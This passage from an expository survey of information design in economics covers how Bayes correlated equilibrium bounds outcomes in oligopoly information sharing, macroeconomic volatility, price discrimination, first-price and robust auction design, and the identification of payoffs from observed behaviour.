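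The result for the mean, the formula for the standard deviation and the limits on the correlations all hold even if the distributions aren't normal, though some combinations within the limits may then be impossible.

### Should competitors share what they know?

The same formulas show that the best information for the firms is whatever makes each firm's output vary most. A firm that obeys produces an amount *a* equal to the price it expects, so its profit, *a* × price − ½*a*², averages half the mean of *a*². Mean output is fixed at 2, so expected profit is 2 plus half the variance of the firm's output.

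Following demand more closely always raises this variance, so in the best outcome *d* is at its maximum, √*c*. The standard deviation of output is then √*c*/(1 + 4*c*), which is highest when *c* = 0.25. For other markets with *r* below −1, the best value of *c* is −1/*r*. If *r* is between −1 and 0, firms do best when they all know demand exactly.

Earlier economists had reached a starker conclusion. In 1983 Richard Clarke showed that firms competing on quantity, with constant marginal costs and uncertain demand, would never agree in advance to pool their separate market research through a trade association.

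Firms can earn less when they share information about demand. In one example, two firms with no costs produce *a*₁ and *a*₂ and face a price of 12 + *z*₁ + *z*₂ − *a*₁ − *a*₂, where *z*₁ and *z*₂ are independent and each equals +3 or −3 with equal probability. Firm 1 knows *z*₁ and firm 2 knows *z*₂. If they don't share what they know, each produces 5.5 when its own value is +3 and 2.5 when it is −3, and earns 18.25 on average. If they share it, each produces 6 when both values are +3, 4 when they differ and 2 when both are −3, and earns 18 on average. Sharing helps a firm predict demand, but it also leads its rival to expand at the same time.

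Later work found that firms would share all their information if their marginal costs rose steeply enough. But in that literature, firms would always share either all of it or none. Bergemann and Morris attribute this result to an assumption that the association sends every firm the same message.

In the earlier market with many producers, suppose each firm has a private report with a noise variance of 9. If the firms share nothing, their outputs have a correlation of 0.1 and each expects a profit of 2.026. With so many firms, the average of all the reports reveals demand exactly. If the association publishes that average, each firm's expected profit falls to 2.020, so secrecy is the more profitable of these two policies.

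The association could instead send each firm the average with independent noise of variance 4.5 added. Combined with the firm's own report, this is as informative as a single report with a noise variance of 3. Firms then learn more about demand without all learning the same thing. The correlation between outputs rises to 0.25 and profit rises to 2.031, the most that any information allows.

Clarke's conclusion still holds when the firms' own research is good. If the noise variance is below 3, the correlation is above 0.25 before anyone shares anything, and no disclosure is best. With few firms, the ideal correlation can even be negative, so that one firm tends to expand when another contracts.

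### How volatile can an economy be?

In the table above, average output varies most when every firm knows demand. This is true for any *r* in the model, because the standard deviation of average output is at most *s* × *c* × SD(*θ*)/(1 − *rc*), which is highest when *c* = 1. But Bergemann, Tibor Heumann and Morris showed in *Information and volatility* (2015) that if firms also face shocks of their own, ignorance does not always dampen fluctuations in the economy as a whole.

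Suppose each firm wants its output to match its own productivity, *θ* + *εᵢ*, where *θ* is common to all firms and *εᵢ* is independent across firms. Firms don't affect each other, so *r* = 0 and each produces whatever it expects its productivity to be. If every firm knows its own productivity exactly, the *εᵢ* terms cancel out across the economy, so average output equals *θ* and has the same variance.

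Information can make average output more volatile than this, up to a limit that Bergemann and Morris give in their survey:

largest Var(*A*) = ¼ × [SD(*θ*) + √(Var(*θ*) + Var(*ε*))]².

Obedience implies this limit. Split a firm's output into the average *A* and the firm's deviation from it, *D*.

1. Output must be the best prediction of productivity given the recommendation, so the variance of output equals its covariance with productivity: Var(*A*) + Var(*D*) = Cov(*A*, *θ*) + Cov(*D*, *ε*).
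2. A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations. Rearranging then gives Var(*A*) − SD(*A*) × SD(*θ*) ≤ SD(*D*) × SD(*ε*) − Var(*D*).
3. The right-hand side is largest when SD(*D*) is half of SD(*ε*), where it equals Var(*ε*)/4.
4. Solving the resulting quadratic inequality for SD(*A*) gives the formula.

If both shocks have a variance of 1, the largest possible variance of average output is about 1.46, compared with 1 when each firm knows its own productivity. This maximum occurs when each firm sees only a single signal that mixes the two shocks, 0.29*εᵢ* + 0.71*θ*, with no other noise. A firm's best prediction of its productivity is 1.71 times this signal, so a common shock of 1 raises average output by 1.21. Because firms can't tell how much of their signal is common, they react to a common shock partly as if it were a larger individual shock. Robert Lucas's 1972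 model of the business cycle relied on a similar confusion between economy-wide and individual shocks.

The result is strangest when common shocks are tiny. With the variance of individual shocks held at 1:

| Variance of the common shock | Variance of average output if firms know their own productivity | Largest possible variance of average output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.46 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
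| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| Approaching 0 | Approaching 0 | Approaching 0.25 |

In the last case, the common shock no longer affects any firm's productivity, but it can still affect every firm's information. For example, each firm might receive a report on its own productivity, with all the reports sharing an error that varies as much as productivity does. A rational firm gives such a report half weight. Average output then moves by half the shared error, so its variance is ¼, even though average productivity barely changes.

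The variance of output can reach this limit, as it does with the mixed signal, but it can also be zero, because firms that know only the prior never change their output. The formula still provides a test. If both shocks have a variance of 1, a measured output variance of 2 would exceed the limit, so something other than firms' information would have to explain it. Bergemann and Morris describe the limit as rising linearly with the variance of individual shocks. By the formula, this is only approximately true unless there is no common shock, since each extra unit of that variance raises the limit by between a quarter and a half.

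Market rules can impose tighter limits. Bergemann, Heumann and Morris (2021), in *Information, market power, and price volatility*, study traders who submit schedules stating how much they will buy at each possible price. In that market, the variance of the price is below the variance of the aggregate shock, whatever the traders know. But market power can range from almost zero to so great that trade stops, even when information is arbitrarily close to complete.

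### Price discrimination

A seller who knows more about customers can charge them different prices. Bergemann, Benjamin Brooks and Morris studied how this can affect profits and consumers in *The Limits of Price Discrimination* (2015). In their model, the seller is the only player, the action is the price, and the payoff state is the most a given consumer would pay.

In the example from Bergemann and Morris's survey, the good costs nothing to make, and consumers value it at 1, 2 or 3 in equal numbers. Without further information, the seller charges 2. Two thirds of consumers buy, so profit is 4/3 per consumer. Consumers with a value of 3 gain 1 each, which makes consumer surplus 1/3 per consumer.

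Three limits hold whatever the seller learns:

- Consumer surplus can't be negative, because nobody has to buy.
- Profit can't fall below 4/3, because the seller could ignore the information and charge everyone 2.
- Profit and consumer surplus can't add up to more than 2, the average value of the good.

Consumer surplus is therefore between 0 and 2/3, and profit is between 4/3 and 2. These limits enclose a triangle on a graph of profit against consumer surplus. Surprisingly, the theorem shows that each point in the triangle can arise under some information, whatever the distribution of values.

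One division of the market reaches three important points at once. Imagine 18 consumers, six with each value, whom the seller can sort into three groups but can't tell apart within a group:

| Group | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 | Prices that bring in most revenue | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2 | 4 | 1, 2 or 3 | 12 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3 | 6 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 6 |

(The survey labels group C as the consumers with a value of 1, but the shares it gives show that their value is 2.)

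Total revenue is 24, or 4/3 per consumer, just as with a single price. In groups A and B the seller is indifferent between several prices, and the choice between them decides what consumers get:

- Charging the lowest of these prices, 1 in group A and 2 in the others, means that everyone buys. Consumers gain 12 in total, or 2/3 each.
- Charging the highest, 3 in groups A and B and 2 in group C, leaves consumers with nothing. Six people with a value of 1 and three with a value of 2 don't buy at all.
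- Charging 2 everywhere gives the same result as having no information.

The remaining points are mixtures. For example, the seller might learn the exact value of a randomly chosen half of the consumers and see only the groups for the rest. If the seller in those groups charges the lowest price half the time and the highest price the other half, profit is 5/3 and consumer surplus is 1/6.

The general proof uses the same kind of groups. Whatever single price is best for the whole market, the market can be divided into groups that each include some consumers who value the good at exactly that price, with the seller indifferent between charging any of the values found in the group. The original price is then still optimal in every group, so the division can't raise profit.

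Kuwahara (2026), in *A Note on 'The Limits of Price Discrimination'*, found an error in another part of the 2015 paper, which claimed that every outcome can arise from a division with just one group for each price. The paper defined a group by its mix of values, so it couldn't distinguish two groups with the same mix. If values are 1 and 2 in equal numbers, a seller who tosses a coin between the two prices creates two such groups. Labelling the groups by price as well as by mix solves the problem, and a BCE already has such labels because it records the price recommended in each case. The main theorem doesn't depend on the mistaken claim.

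To bring about the best outcome for consumers, someone would have to know every consumer's value and commit to telling the seller only which group each consumer is in. Bergemann and Morris point out that consumers wouldn't report their values truthfully, since each would claim a low value to get into group A. So 2/3 is a correct upper bound, but it is optimistic to expect a data broker or a privacy law to achieve it.

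Chen, Shi and Zhang (2025), in *Welfare of Competitive Price Discrimination with Captive Consumers*, study competition between two firms that each have some customers who would never buy from the other. The division of the market that is best for the firms always leaves consumers worse off than uniform pricing does. The division that is best for consumers sometimes benefits the firms too.

### What if the seller can't learn everything?

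In the triangle, the seller can learn exactly what each consumer would pay, but a real seller has to guess, even with a complete profile of the customer. *Good Data and Bad Data* (Farboodi, Haghpanah and Shourideh, 2025) therefore lets the seller learn only a customer's type, such as location or age, and gives each type its own downward-sloping demand curve.

Suppose there are two types of consumer, whose demands at price *p* are 10 − *p* and 14 − *p*. A seller who can't tell them apart charges 6, sells 12 units and earns 72. A seller who can tell them apart charges 5 and 7, still sells 12 units and earns 74. Consumer surplus falls from 40 to 37, so consumers lose more than the seller gains. Arthur Pigou showed in 1920 that price discrimination is harmful with straight-line demand curves like these. Farboodi and colleagues prove a stronger result: any additional information about types does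 further harm, however much the seller already has.

Their general result says when such a one-way prediction is possible, for consumer surplus, total surplus or a weighted combination of consumer surplus and profit. It requires three things:

1. The best price for any one type must be within the range of prices over which every other type's demand varies.
2. All the demand curves must be mixtures of the same two curves.
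3. Those two curves must themselves pass a test, which combines how much information spreads out the prices each type faces, which type gets more of the price cuts, and whether the cuts are larger than the increases.

As each type's demand gets closer to a single known value, the conditions fail, and more information can help or harm. The wide range in the 2015 theorem therefore comes from assuming that a seller could find out a great deal. This is useful to regulators, who can often estimate the demand of different groups but find it hard to monitor what a firm knows.

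The seller's gain from charging different groups different prices is also limited. *Third Degree Price Discrimination versus Uniform Pricing* shows that the best single price earns at least half as much as the best set of separate prices if each group's profit is a concave function of price and demand in all groups covers the same range of prices. If either condition fails, a single price can earn an arbitrarily small fraction of what separate prices would.

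### What if the analyst doesn't know demand?

All these results assume that the demand curve is known. In *The Limits of Price Discrimination When the Market Is Unknown*, Tekdir (2026) assumes that the analyst knows only which values are possible. If these values are 1, 2 and 3, profit can be anything from 1 to 3, but consumers' maximum gain rises surprisingly little.

Suppose profit is 4/3, as before. No price can earn more than this, so at most two thirds of consumers can have a value of 2 or more, and at most four ninths can have a value of 3. The average value is therefore at most 1 + 2/3 + 4/9 = 19/9. Subtracting the profit leaves at most 7/9 for consumers, compared with 2/3 when the three values are known to be equally common. The highest consumer surplus at any level of profit is 5/6, which occurs if the whole market has the same mix of values as group A and the seller charges 1. If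 values can be anything up to some maximum, consumers gain at most about 37% of that maximum on average.

Thereze and Vaidya (2026), in *Price Discrimination and Revealed Consumer Welfare*, study what an analyst can learn about consumers' gains and losses from past sales data, using only prices and quantities. They assume that overall demand stays the same and that the seller always maximises revenue.

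Take the seller with two types of customer again, but suppose the analyst sees only that 12 units sold at a price of 6, and that later 5 units sold at 5 and 7 units sold at 7. In the high-price group:

- At least 7 units would have sold at any price between 6 and 7, so the group lost at least 7.
- The seller earned 49 from this group and could not have earned more at any other price, so demand at price *p* was at most 49/*p*. Adding this up between 6 and 7 gives a loss of at most 7.55.

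In the low-price group:

- At a price of 6, the high-price group would have bought at most 49/6, or 8.17 units. The low-price group must have bought the other 3.83, and each of those units is now cheaper by 1, so the group gained at least 3.83.
- The seller earned 25 from this group, so demand was at most 25/*p*, and the gain was at most 4.56.

Consumers as a whole therefore lost between 2.4 and 3.7. The true loss was 3. The analyst can establish that consumers lost without knowing either demand curve or anything about the seller's information. Other data could leave it unclear whether consumers gained or lost. Some data would rule out price discrimination as the explanation, such as a fall in total revenue after the seller began to charge different prices.

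## What can be said about auctions without knowing what bidders know?

In a first-price auction, bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins and pays their bid. A higher bid makes winning more likely but less profitable. To balance the two, a bidder has to predict the other bids, which depend on what the other bidders know.

The usual analysis assumes private values, meaning that each bidder knows what the item is worth to them but knows only how likely each possible value is for the others. If two bidders have independent values spread evenly between 0 and 1, each bids half their value in equilibrium, and the seller earns 1/3 on average. An offshore oil lease instead has a common value, meaning that it is worth roughly the same to every company, but no company knows how much oil it will find. Economists have no standard assumption about what bidders know in such an auction.

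The choice of assumption matters a great deal. Suppose two bidders compete for an item whose common value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so that it is worth 1/2 on average:

| What the bidders know | Seller's average revenue | Bidders' average gain, in total |
|---|---|---|
| Both know only the prior | 1/2 | 0 |
| Both know the exact value | 1/2 | 0 |
| One knows the exact value, the other only the prior | 1/3 | 1/6 |

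Bidders with identical information push the price up to the item's expected value. In the last case, the informed bidder bids half the value, and the uninformed bidder picks a bid at random between 0 and 1/2. The uninformed bidder only breaks even on average, because a bid of 0.3, for example, wins only if the informed bidder bids less than 0.3. The item is then worth less than 0.6, and 0.3 on average. Winning therefore lowers the uninformed bidder's estimate of the item's value, which is known as the winner's curse.

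### The lowest possible winning bids

In *First-Price Auctions with General Information Structures*, Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2017) worked out how low the winning bids can be across all information structures and equilibria. In their model the bidders' values are the payoff state and the bids are the actions, so the possible outcomes are the BCEs of the auction. For the two bidders above, the lowest possible revenue is 1/6.

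Revenue can't fall to zero, because if both bidders always bid nothing, either could win every time by bidding slightly more. Bergemann and colleagues get an exact bound from a similar deviation, in which a bidder picks some amount *b* and bids *b* whenever they would have bid less. This changes the outcome only when the winning bid would have been below *b*, in which case the deviating bidder now wins for certain and pays *b*. The gain or loss depends only on the winning bids, so the analyst can ignore the losing ones.

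Let *β*(*v*) be the winning bid when the item is worth *v*. Suppose *β*(*v*) rises with *v* and each bidder wins half the time.

1. Consider deviating up to *b* = *β*(*w*), the winning bid for an item worth *w*. This affects only the auctions in which *v* is below *w*. Without the deviation, a bidder wins half of these and earns ½ ∫₀ʷ (*v* − *β*(*v*)) d*v*. With it, the bidder wins them all and earns ∫₀ʷ (*v* − *β*(*w*)) d*v*.
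2. In equilibrium the second amount can't exceed the first. Rearranging gives

The bids satisfy *β*(*w*) ≥ *w*/4 + (1/(2*w*)) × ∫₀ʷ *β*(*v*) d*v*. Bids can't be negative, so *β*(*w*) is at least *w*/4. This holds for every value, so the integral is at least *w*²/8, which raises the bound to *w*/4 + *w*/16, or 0.3125*w*. Putting the new bound into the integral raises it again to 0.328*w*, and further rounds approach *w*/3.

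The winning bid is therefore at least *v*/3, and since *v* averages 1/2, revenue is at least 1/6. Bergemann and colleagues derive the same function by a slightly different argument. They also justify the assumption that low winning bids go with low values. This pairing makes the deviation least tempting, because the extra items the bidder wins by deviating are the least valuable. Any other pairing would therefore require higher bids.

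The result covers the whole distribution of winning bids as well as their average. Whatever the two bidders know, the winning bid is below 0.1 in at most 30% of auctions.

### Information that leads to the lowest bids

Bergemann and colleagues show that revenue can be this low by describing information that produces it. The two bidders get independent signals, each the square of a random number between 0 and 1, and the item is worth the higher of the two signals. In equilibrium, each bidder bids a third of their own signal.

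A bidder with a signal of 0.36 is supposed to bid 0.12. This bid wins when the other signal is lower, which happens 60% of the time. The item is then worth 0.36, so the bidder gains 0.24 from each win and 0.144 on average. A bid of 1/3 would win every time. The item would then be worth 0.477 on average, because its value is sometimes the other, higher signal, and subtracting the price of 0.333 leaves 0.144 again. Every bid between 0.12 and 1/3 gives the same average gain, while bids below 0.12 give less. A bid of 0.03, for example, wins only 30% of the time and gains 0.099 on average.

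If the bidders have this information, the seller would do better to set a fixed price than to hold an auction. Even a bidder with a signal of zero expects the item to be worth 1/3, so a price of 1/3 would always attract a buyer and double the revenue. But a seller who doesn't know what the bidders know can't rely on this. If both bidders knew the exact value, the item would go unsold a third of the time at that price, and revenue would be only 2/9.

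More bidders raise the minimum, though less than one might expect. Bergemann and colleagues' general formula gives a lowest winning bid of *v* × (*N* − 1)/(2*N* − 1) for *N* bidders with this common value:

| Number of bidders | Lowest possible revenue | Share of the item's average value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.167 | 33% |
| 3 | 0.200 | 40% |
| 10 | 0.237 | 47% |
| Very many | Approaching 0.25 | Approaching 50% |

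### Bidders with different values

The bound also applies when the item is worth different amounts to different people. It then depends on the losing bidders' average value for the item, because a bidder who deviates by bidding more wins items they would otherwise have lost. If the prior treats all bidders alike, some information structure produces exactly the lowest distribution of winning bids. Otherwise the bound still holds, but winning bids may never be that low.

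Suppose again that two bidders have independent values between 0 and 1. If the bidder with the higher value always wins, the sale creates 2/3 on average, which the seller and the winner divide between them. Bidders may not know their own values exactly, since a company can be unsure how well an oil field would suit its equipment. If the analyst allows for this, the range of outcomes is very wide:

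- Revenue can reach the full 2/3. This happens when bidders have a good idea how high the highest value is but little idea who has it, so they compete away all their gains.
- Revenue can fall to 5/3 − π/2, or about 0.096, by the general formula.
- The item can always go to the bidder who values it less, so that the sale creates only 1/3.

The last outcome arises if each bidder sees only the *other* bidder's value and bids half of it. A bidder who sees 0.8 and bids 0.4 wins whenever their own value is below 0.8. It is then 0.4 on average, so they break even, and no other bid would do better. (In their 2018 summary, Bergemann and colleagues have each bidder bid the full amount they see, but then the winner would always lose money.)

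Assuming that each bidder knows at least their own value narrows the range considerably. If nobody bids more than their own value, a bidder with a value of 0.8 can bid 0.4 and win at least 40% of the time, because the other bidder's value is below 0.4 that often. In general, bidding half of a value *v* guarantees an average gain of at least *v*²/4. The two bidders together therefore keep at least 1/6, and the seller gets at most 1/2. The auction also wastes less value. Vasilis Syrgkanis and Éva Tardos showed that a first-price auction with independent private values always achieves at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the highest possible total. However, Bergemann and colleagues have a formula for the lowest revenue only when each bidder's value can take just two levels.

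### Comparing auction rules

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Bidders who know their own value can safely bid it. But there is also an equilibrium in which one bidder bids 1 and the other bids 0. The winner pays nothing, and the loser could win only by paying at least as much as the item is worth to them. The lowest possible revenue is therefore zero, even if bidders know their own values.

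Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2018), in *Revenue Guarantee Equivalence*, rank auctions by this lowest revenue, which they call the revenue guarantee. They compare the first-price auction with all formats that match its average revenue when bidders have symmetric, independent private values. These include the second-price auction and the all-pay auction, in which losers also pay their bids. None has a higher guarantee than the first-price auction.

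That advantage depends on how much information and which equilibria the analyst allows. Bergemann and Morris note that Paul Milgrom and Robert Weber's classic 1982 comparison of auction formats covered only affiliated signals. Roughly, signals are affiliated if a high signal for one bidder makes high signals for the others more likely. If we consider only symmetric settings with affiliated signals, and only equilibria in which higher signals lead to higher bids, first-price, second-price and English auctions all have the same guarantee.

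### Working backwards from bids to values

An analyst with auction records usually has the opposite problem, knowing the bids but not the values. Tamer and colleagues use the obedience conditions to find every distribution of values that could have led to the observed bids, without specifying what the bidders knew.

Write *φ*(*b*) for the share of auctions in which the bidders made the combination of bids *b*. The unknowns are the probabilities *x*(*v* | *b*) that the common value was *v* when the bids were *b*. They must satisfy

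Σ *φ*(*b*) × *x*(*v* | *b*) × [*uᵢ*(*b*, *v*) − *uᵢ*(*bᵢ′*, *b₋ᵢ*, *v*)] ≥ 0

for every bidder *i*, every bid that *i* makes and every alternative *bᵢ′*. The sum runs over all values and over all bid combinations that include that bid by *i*. A distribution of values *π* is consistent with the data if some such probabilities also satisfy

*π*(*v*) = Σ *φ*(*b*) × *x*(*v* | *b*) for every value *v*.

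These are the usual BCE conditions, except that the analyst knows the behaviour and has to find the prior. They are still linear, so two linear programs give the lowest and highest possible average value. If the records include only winning bids, the analyst can replace *φ* with constraints on how often the winning bid is below each amount.

We can learn far more from the full record of bids than from average revenue. Suppose there are two bidders and the item is never worth more than 20. If we know only that the winning bid averages 5, the average value could be anything from 5 to 15. The lower limit holds because bidders would otherwise lose money, and the upper one follows from Bergemann, Brooks and Morris's bound. If we also know that the winning bid is *always* 5, the average value must be exactly 5. If it were 7, say, the bidders would share an average gain of 2, so at least one of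 them would get 1 or less. That bidder could get almost 2 by always bidding slightly more than 5. The same argument rules out any other average above 5.

Comparing the observed winning bids with Bergemann, Brooks and Morris's lowest distribution is not enough to detect bids that are inconsistent with equilibrium. Suppose an item is worth 20 with a probability of 43.75% and otherwise worth nothing, so its average value is 8.75. Winning bids in the lowest distribution for this item never exceed 5, so a constant bid of 5 passes the check, although no equilibrium produces it. To rule it out, the analyst has to work out what a bidder would gain by deviating from the observed bids.

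### When each bidder has a private value

With private values, the analyst takes each bidder's own value as minimum information, so obedience must hold separately for each value. The program remains linear if values can be correlated in any way. Assuming that values are independent would normally make it nonlinear, because the probability of two values occurring together is then a product of unknowns. But with private values, what a bidder gains by changing their bid doesn't depend on what the item is worth to anyone else, so Tamer and colleagues can work with each bidder's distribution of values separately and keep the program linear. If no solution exists in which all bidders have the same distribution, the analyst can reject the assumption of symmetric, independent private values. However, the analyst can't learn from the bids how values are correlated, because extra signals could explain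 any correlation in the bids.

If bids vary continuously, there is also a direct formula for a bidder's value:

*v* = *b* + *G*(*b*)/*g*(*b*).

Here *G*(*b*) is the chance that all the other bids are below *b*, given that this bidder bids *b*, and *g*(*b*) is the rate at which that chance rises as the bid increases. If there is one rival, whose bids are spread evenly between 0 and 1/2, a bid of 0.3 wins 60% of the time and *g* is 2, so the bidder's value is 0.3 + 0.6/2 = 0.6. Econometricians had already used this formula for bidders who have no information about each other.

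Tamer and colleagues state that with independent values the formula recovers each bidder's distribution of values exactly, even if bidders have extra information, but this seems too strong. A bidder with a value of 0.8 who has heard that the rival is weak might make the same bid as one with a value of 0.5 who has heard nothing. Their chances of winning differ, but the data show only the average chance for everyone who makes that bid, so the formula gives a weighted average of the two values. It gives the exact value if each bid comes from only one value. Without that assumption, the analyst needs the linear program and gets a range.

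### Sampling error, simulations and oil leases

The program needs the true frequencies of bids, and an analyst has only a sample. By chance, a sample may violate an obedience condition that the true frequencies satisfy. Tamer and colleagues therefore let each inequality fail by a small amount, and also widen the resulting range slightly. For *N* auctions with *n* bidders, *k* possible bids and payoffs between −*H* and *H*, they allow each inequality to fail by

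2*H* × √(ln(4*nk*²/*δ*)/*N*).

With this allowance, the widened range contains the true range with probability at least 1 − *δ*, for any number of auctions, but the estimate is very cautious. For two bidders who bid whole numbers from 0 to 20, the allowance at 90% confidence is 0.41 with 100,000 auctions but 5.8 with 500, which is too large to be useful if the item is worth about 4.

A less cautious method is to repeat the calculation on many small random subsets of the data and set the allowance according to how much the results vary. This is called subsampling, and its confidence level is only approximate in small samples. Tamer and colleagues tested it on simulated auctions in which the value came from a known type of distribution with one unknown parameter:

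| Distribution of values | True parameter | Range with perfect data | Range with 100 auctions | Range with 500 auctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binomial | 0.2 | 0.19 to 0.22 | 0.16 to 0.25 | 0.17 to 0.25 |
| Poisson | 4 | 4.0 to 4.5 | 1.5 to 6.5 | 3.0 to 5.5 |
| Geometric | 0.2 | 0.17 to 0.22 | 0.04 to 0.66 | 0.15 to 0.28 |

The ranges from samples are at 95% confidence. With perfect data, not knowing the bidders' information adds little uncertainty here. Most of the uncertainty comes from having few auctions. The first result depends partly on knowing the type of distribution. Without that knowledge, the program still estimated the average value accurately in all the simulations, but its bounds on the standard deviation were wide.

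Tamer and colleagues also applied the method to US government auctions of offshore oil leases near Louisiana and Texas. Of the 3,036 auctions, 584 had two bidders. Bids in these averaged \$991 per acre, with a standard deviation of \$1,825. The analysis left out auctions with bids above \$20,000 per acre and assumed that the value per acre followed a normal distribution cut off at \$0 and \$40,000. At 95% confidence, the mean of the normal distribution before the cutoffs was between zero and about \$4,000, and its standard deviation was between almost zero and \$6,000. The average value must be above zero, because the lower cutoff removes negative values.

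These ranges are narrow compared with the \$40,000 limit but wide compared with the bids, so a government would learn little from them about what share of the leases' value it was collecting. The estimates also treat all the leases as draws from one distribution, but Tamer and colleagues point out that an analyst could let the average value depend on the recorded features of each lease.

### What can a seller guarantee?

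So far the rules of the auction have been fixed, but a seller who doesn't know what the bidders know could choose rules that work reasonably well in every case. *Robust Mechanisms Under Common Valuation* (2016) gives a simple limit on the revenue a seller can guarantee from a single buyer whose value is uniform between 0 and 1. If the buyer knows the value exactly, the seller's best policy is a fixed price of 1/2, which earns 1/4 on average. The buyer might know it, so no selling method can guarantee more than 1/4.

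The same reasoning works for any information structure. Brooks and Du (2025), in *Informational Robustness in Mechanism Design*, define the potential of an information structure as the most a seller could earn under it. No auction's guarantee can exceed the potential of any information structure. So if an auction's guarantee equals the potential of some information structure, no other auction has a higher guarantee, and no other information structure is worse for the seller.

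Brooks and Du (2021), in *Optimal Auction Design with Common Values*, found such a pair for bidders with a common value. In their mechanism, called a proportional auction, each bidder names a number, and the total determines how much of the good the seller sells and at what price per unit. Bidders receive and pay for shares in proportion to their numbers. In the standard cases, the amount sold rises linearly with the total until the whole good is sold.

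Suppose the seller sells the whole good once the bidders' numbers add up to 1.8. If two bidders name 0.6 and 0.3, the total is 0.9, so the seller sells half the good, a third to the first bidder and a sixth to the second. If the good is indivisible, these shares are the bidders' chances of winning it. The closest real examples that Brooks and Du could find were the voucher auctions that privatised Soviet state assets in the 1990s.

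With two bidders and a uniformly distributed value, the proportional auction guarantees the seller at least 56% of the item's average value, or 0.28. The first-price auction guarantees only 0.167. We can check the 56% by calculating the potential of the worst information, in which the bidders' signals are independent draws from an exponential distribution with mean 1 and the item's expected value depends only on the sum of the signals.

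1. Write *w*(*x*) for the expected value when the signals total *x*, and *w′*(*x*) for its slope. Bidders can profit from understating their signals, and the seller has to leave them enough to prevent this. With exponential signals, a seller who sells at total *x* can keep *w*(*x*) − *w′*(*x*) on average.
2. For totals up to about 1.79, the worst information has *w*(*x*) = 0.089*eˣ*. The slope of this curve equals its height, so the seller earns nothing by selling.
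3. For higher totals, the two signals together reveal the value exactly, and the seller keeps a positive amount. Averaged over all totals, this comes to 0.28.

No auction can earn more than this if the bidders have this information. In the proportional auction, they would simply name their signals.

The gap between the two auctions widens as the number of bidders grows. The proportional auction's guarantee approaches the item's full average value, less any cost of production, while the first-price auction's guarantee approaches only half of it for a uniform value. Du (2018), the published version of *Robust Mechanisms Under Common Valuation*, had already constructed an auction whose guarantee reaches the full value in this limit. Du's auction also has the highest possible guarantee with one buyer, but not with several. Brooks and Du show that the full value is attainable in the limit even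 if the seller is wrong about the distribution of values.

### Is the worst case the right target?

Brooks and Du raise an objection to their own approach: the bidders in the model all know the information structure, so the seller could ask them what it is and adjust the rules. They answer that an information structure is a convenient description of how people behave, which real bidders couldn't put into words. They also admit that assuming total ignorance is as extreme as assuming perfect knowledge, and offer the former as a benchmark.

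Their 2025 survey argues more positively for worst-case analysis, starting with a story about Roger Myerson. In the late 1970s, Myerson was trying to work out the best auction and had \$100 for computer time. He ran three small examples at 25 cents each. In two of them the bidders' values were correlated, and the seller could earn as much as if the values were public, but only by making each bidder bet on what the others knew. In the third the values were independent, and the bidders' private information limited revenue. Myerson based his theory on the independent case, which leads to familiar auctions with a minimum price.

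The auctions with side bets depend on the seller knowing exactly how the bidders' information is correlated, and could fail badly if the seller were wrong. Brooks and Du argue that the information that is hardest for the seller tends to be simple, and that auctions designed for it still work in other settings. They acknowledge that they have no general definition of "simple".

In *On the Structure of Informationally Robust Optimal Mechanisms* (2024), Brooks and Du extended the method beyond common values. They use two linear programs, one giving a lower limit on the best guarantee and the other an upper limit on the lowest potential. The best guarantee and the lowest potential are equal in the applications they study, which include auctions, trade between one buyer and one seller, and public spending. Common values can also emerge from the analysis without being assumed. In *Information-Robust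 Optimal Auctions* (2022), Brooks and Du found that if the seller knows only the average of each bidder's value, the bidders' values are perfectly correlated in the worst case.

Other researchers make different assumptions about what the seller doesn't know. Kim-Sau Chung and Jeffrey Ely studied bidders who know their own values but may hold any beliefs about each other, without a common prior. As *Revenue Guarantee Equivalence between Dominant-Strategy and Bayesian Mechanisms* (2026) recounts, they showed in 2007 that, under a regularity condition, the best revenue guarantee comes from an auction in which each bidder has a bid that is best whatever the others do. The 2026 paper considers a seller who is unsure how private values are distributed.

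Computer scientists also study sellers who don't know this distribution, and usually measure a guarantee as a share of the revenue that a fully informed seller could earn. *Robustness in Mechanism Design* (2026), a review of their work, reports that a second-price auction with *n* buyers, whose values are independent draws from the same distribution, guarantees a share of 1 − 1/*n*, which is half for two buyers. Some other formats guarantee more. Bergemann, Brooks and Morris, however, put the second-price auction's guarantee for two buyers at zero. The figures differ because the computer scientists assume truthful bids, which excludes the equilibrium in which one buyer bids high and the other bids nothing.

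## Can payoffs be recovered from behaviour when information is unknown?

With the offshore oil leases, the analyst used the companies' bids to infer what the leases were worth. Economists often have to infer payoffs from behaviour in this way, because they can see what firms or voters do but not what those firms or voters stand to gain.

Take the single firm that loses 1 by investing in a bad market, but suppose the analyst doesn't know its gain *x* in a good one. Good and bad markets are equally common, and records show that the firm invests in 90% of good markets and 30% of bad ones. The obedience conditions now restrict *x*:

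- When the firm invests, investing must pay on average, so 0.45*x* − 0.15 ≥ 0 and *x* is at least 1/3.
- When it stays out, investing must not pay on average, so 0.05*x* − 0.35 ≤ 0 and *x* is at most 7.

Every value from 1/3 to 7 is consistent with the records under some information. This range is the identified set, meaning all the parameter values consistent with the data and the analyst's assumptions. It is sharp because it contains no values inconsistent with them. A parameter is point identified if its identified set contains only one value, and partially identified if the set contains more. More records of the same kind wouldn't narrow the range, because the calculation already treats the frequencies as exact.

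The width of the range depends on how the firm behaves. If it invests in half of the good markets and half of the bad ones, both conditions hold only if *x* is exactly 1. If it invests more often in bad markets than in good ones, no value of *x* satisfies both conditions, so the analyst can reject the model.

Caplin and Martin (2015), in *A Testable Theory of Imperfect Perception*, reached the same test from research on perception. They showed that the only observable implication of maximising expected payoff, given beliefs formed by Bayes' rule, is that a person could not do better by replacing one action with another every time they took it. This condition, which Caplin and Martin call "no improving action switches", is the obedience condition for one player.

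### Responsive or well informed?

Now suppose the firm chooses how much to invest, and its best choice is *s* times the level of demand it expects. On average, it invests 0.6 units more for each extra unit of demand. This would happen if the firm knew demand exactly and *s* were 0.6. It would also happen if *s* were 1.2 and the firm had only a report whose errors vary as much as demand itself, because its forecast would then rise by half a unit on average for each extra unit of demand. Bergemann and Morris call this an attribution problem. A strong response to the state may mean that the state matters greatly to players, or that they are well informed about it.

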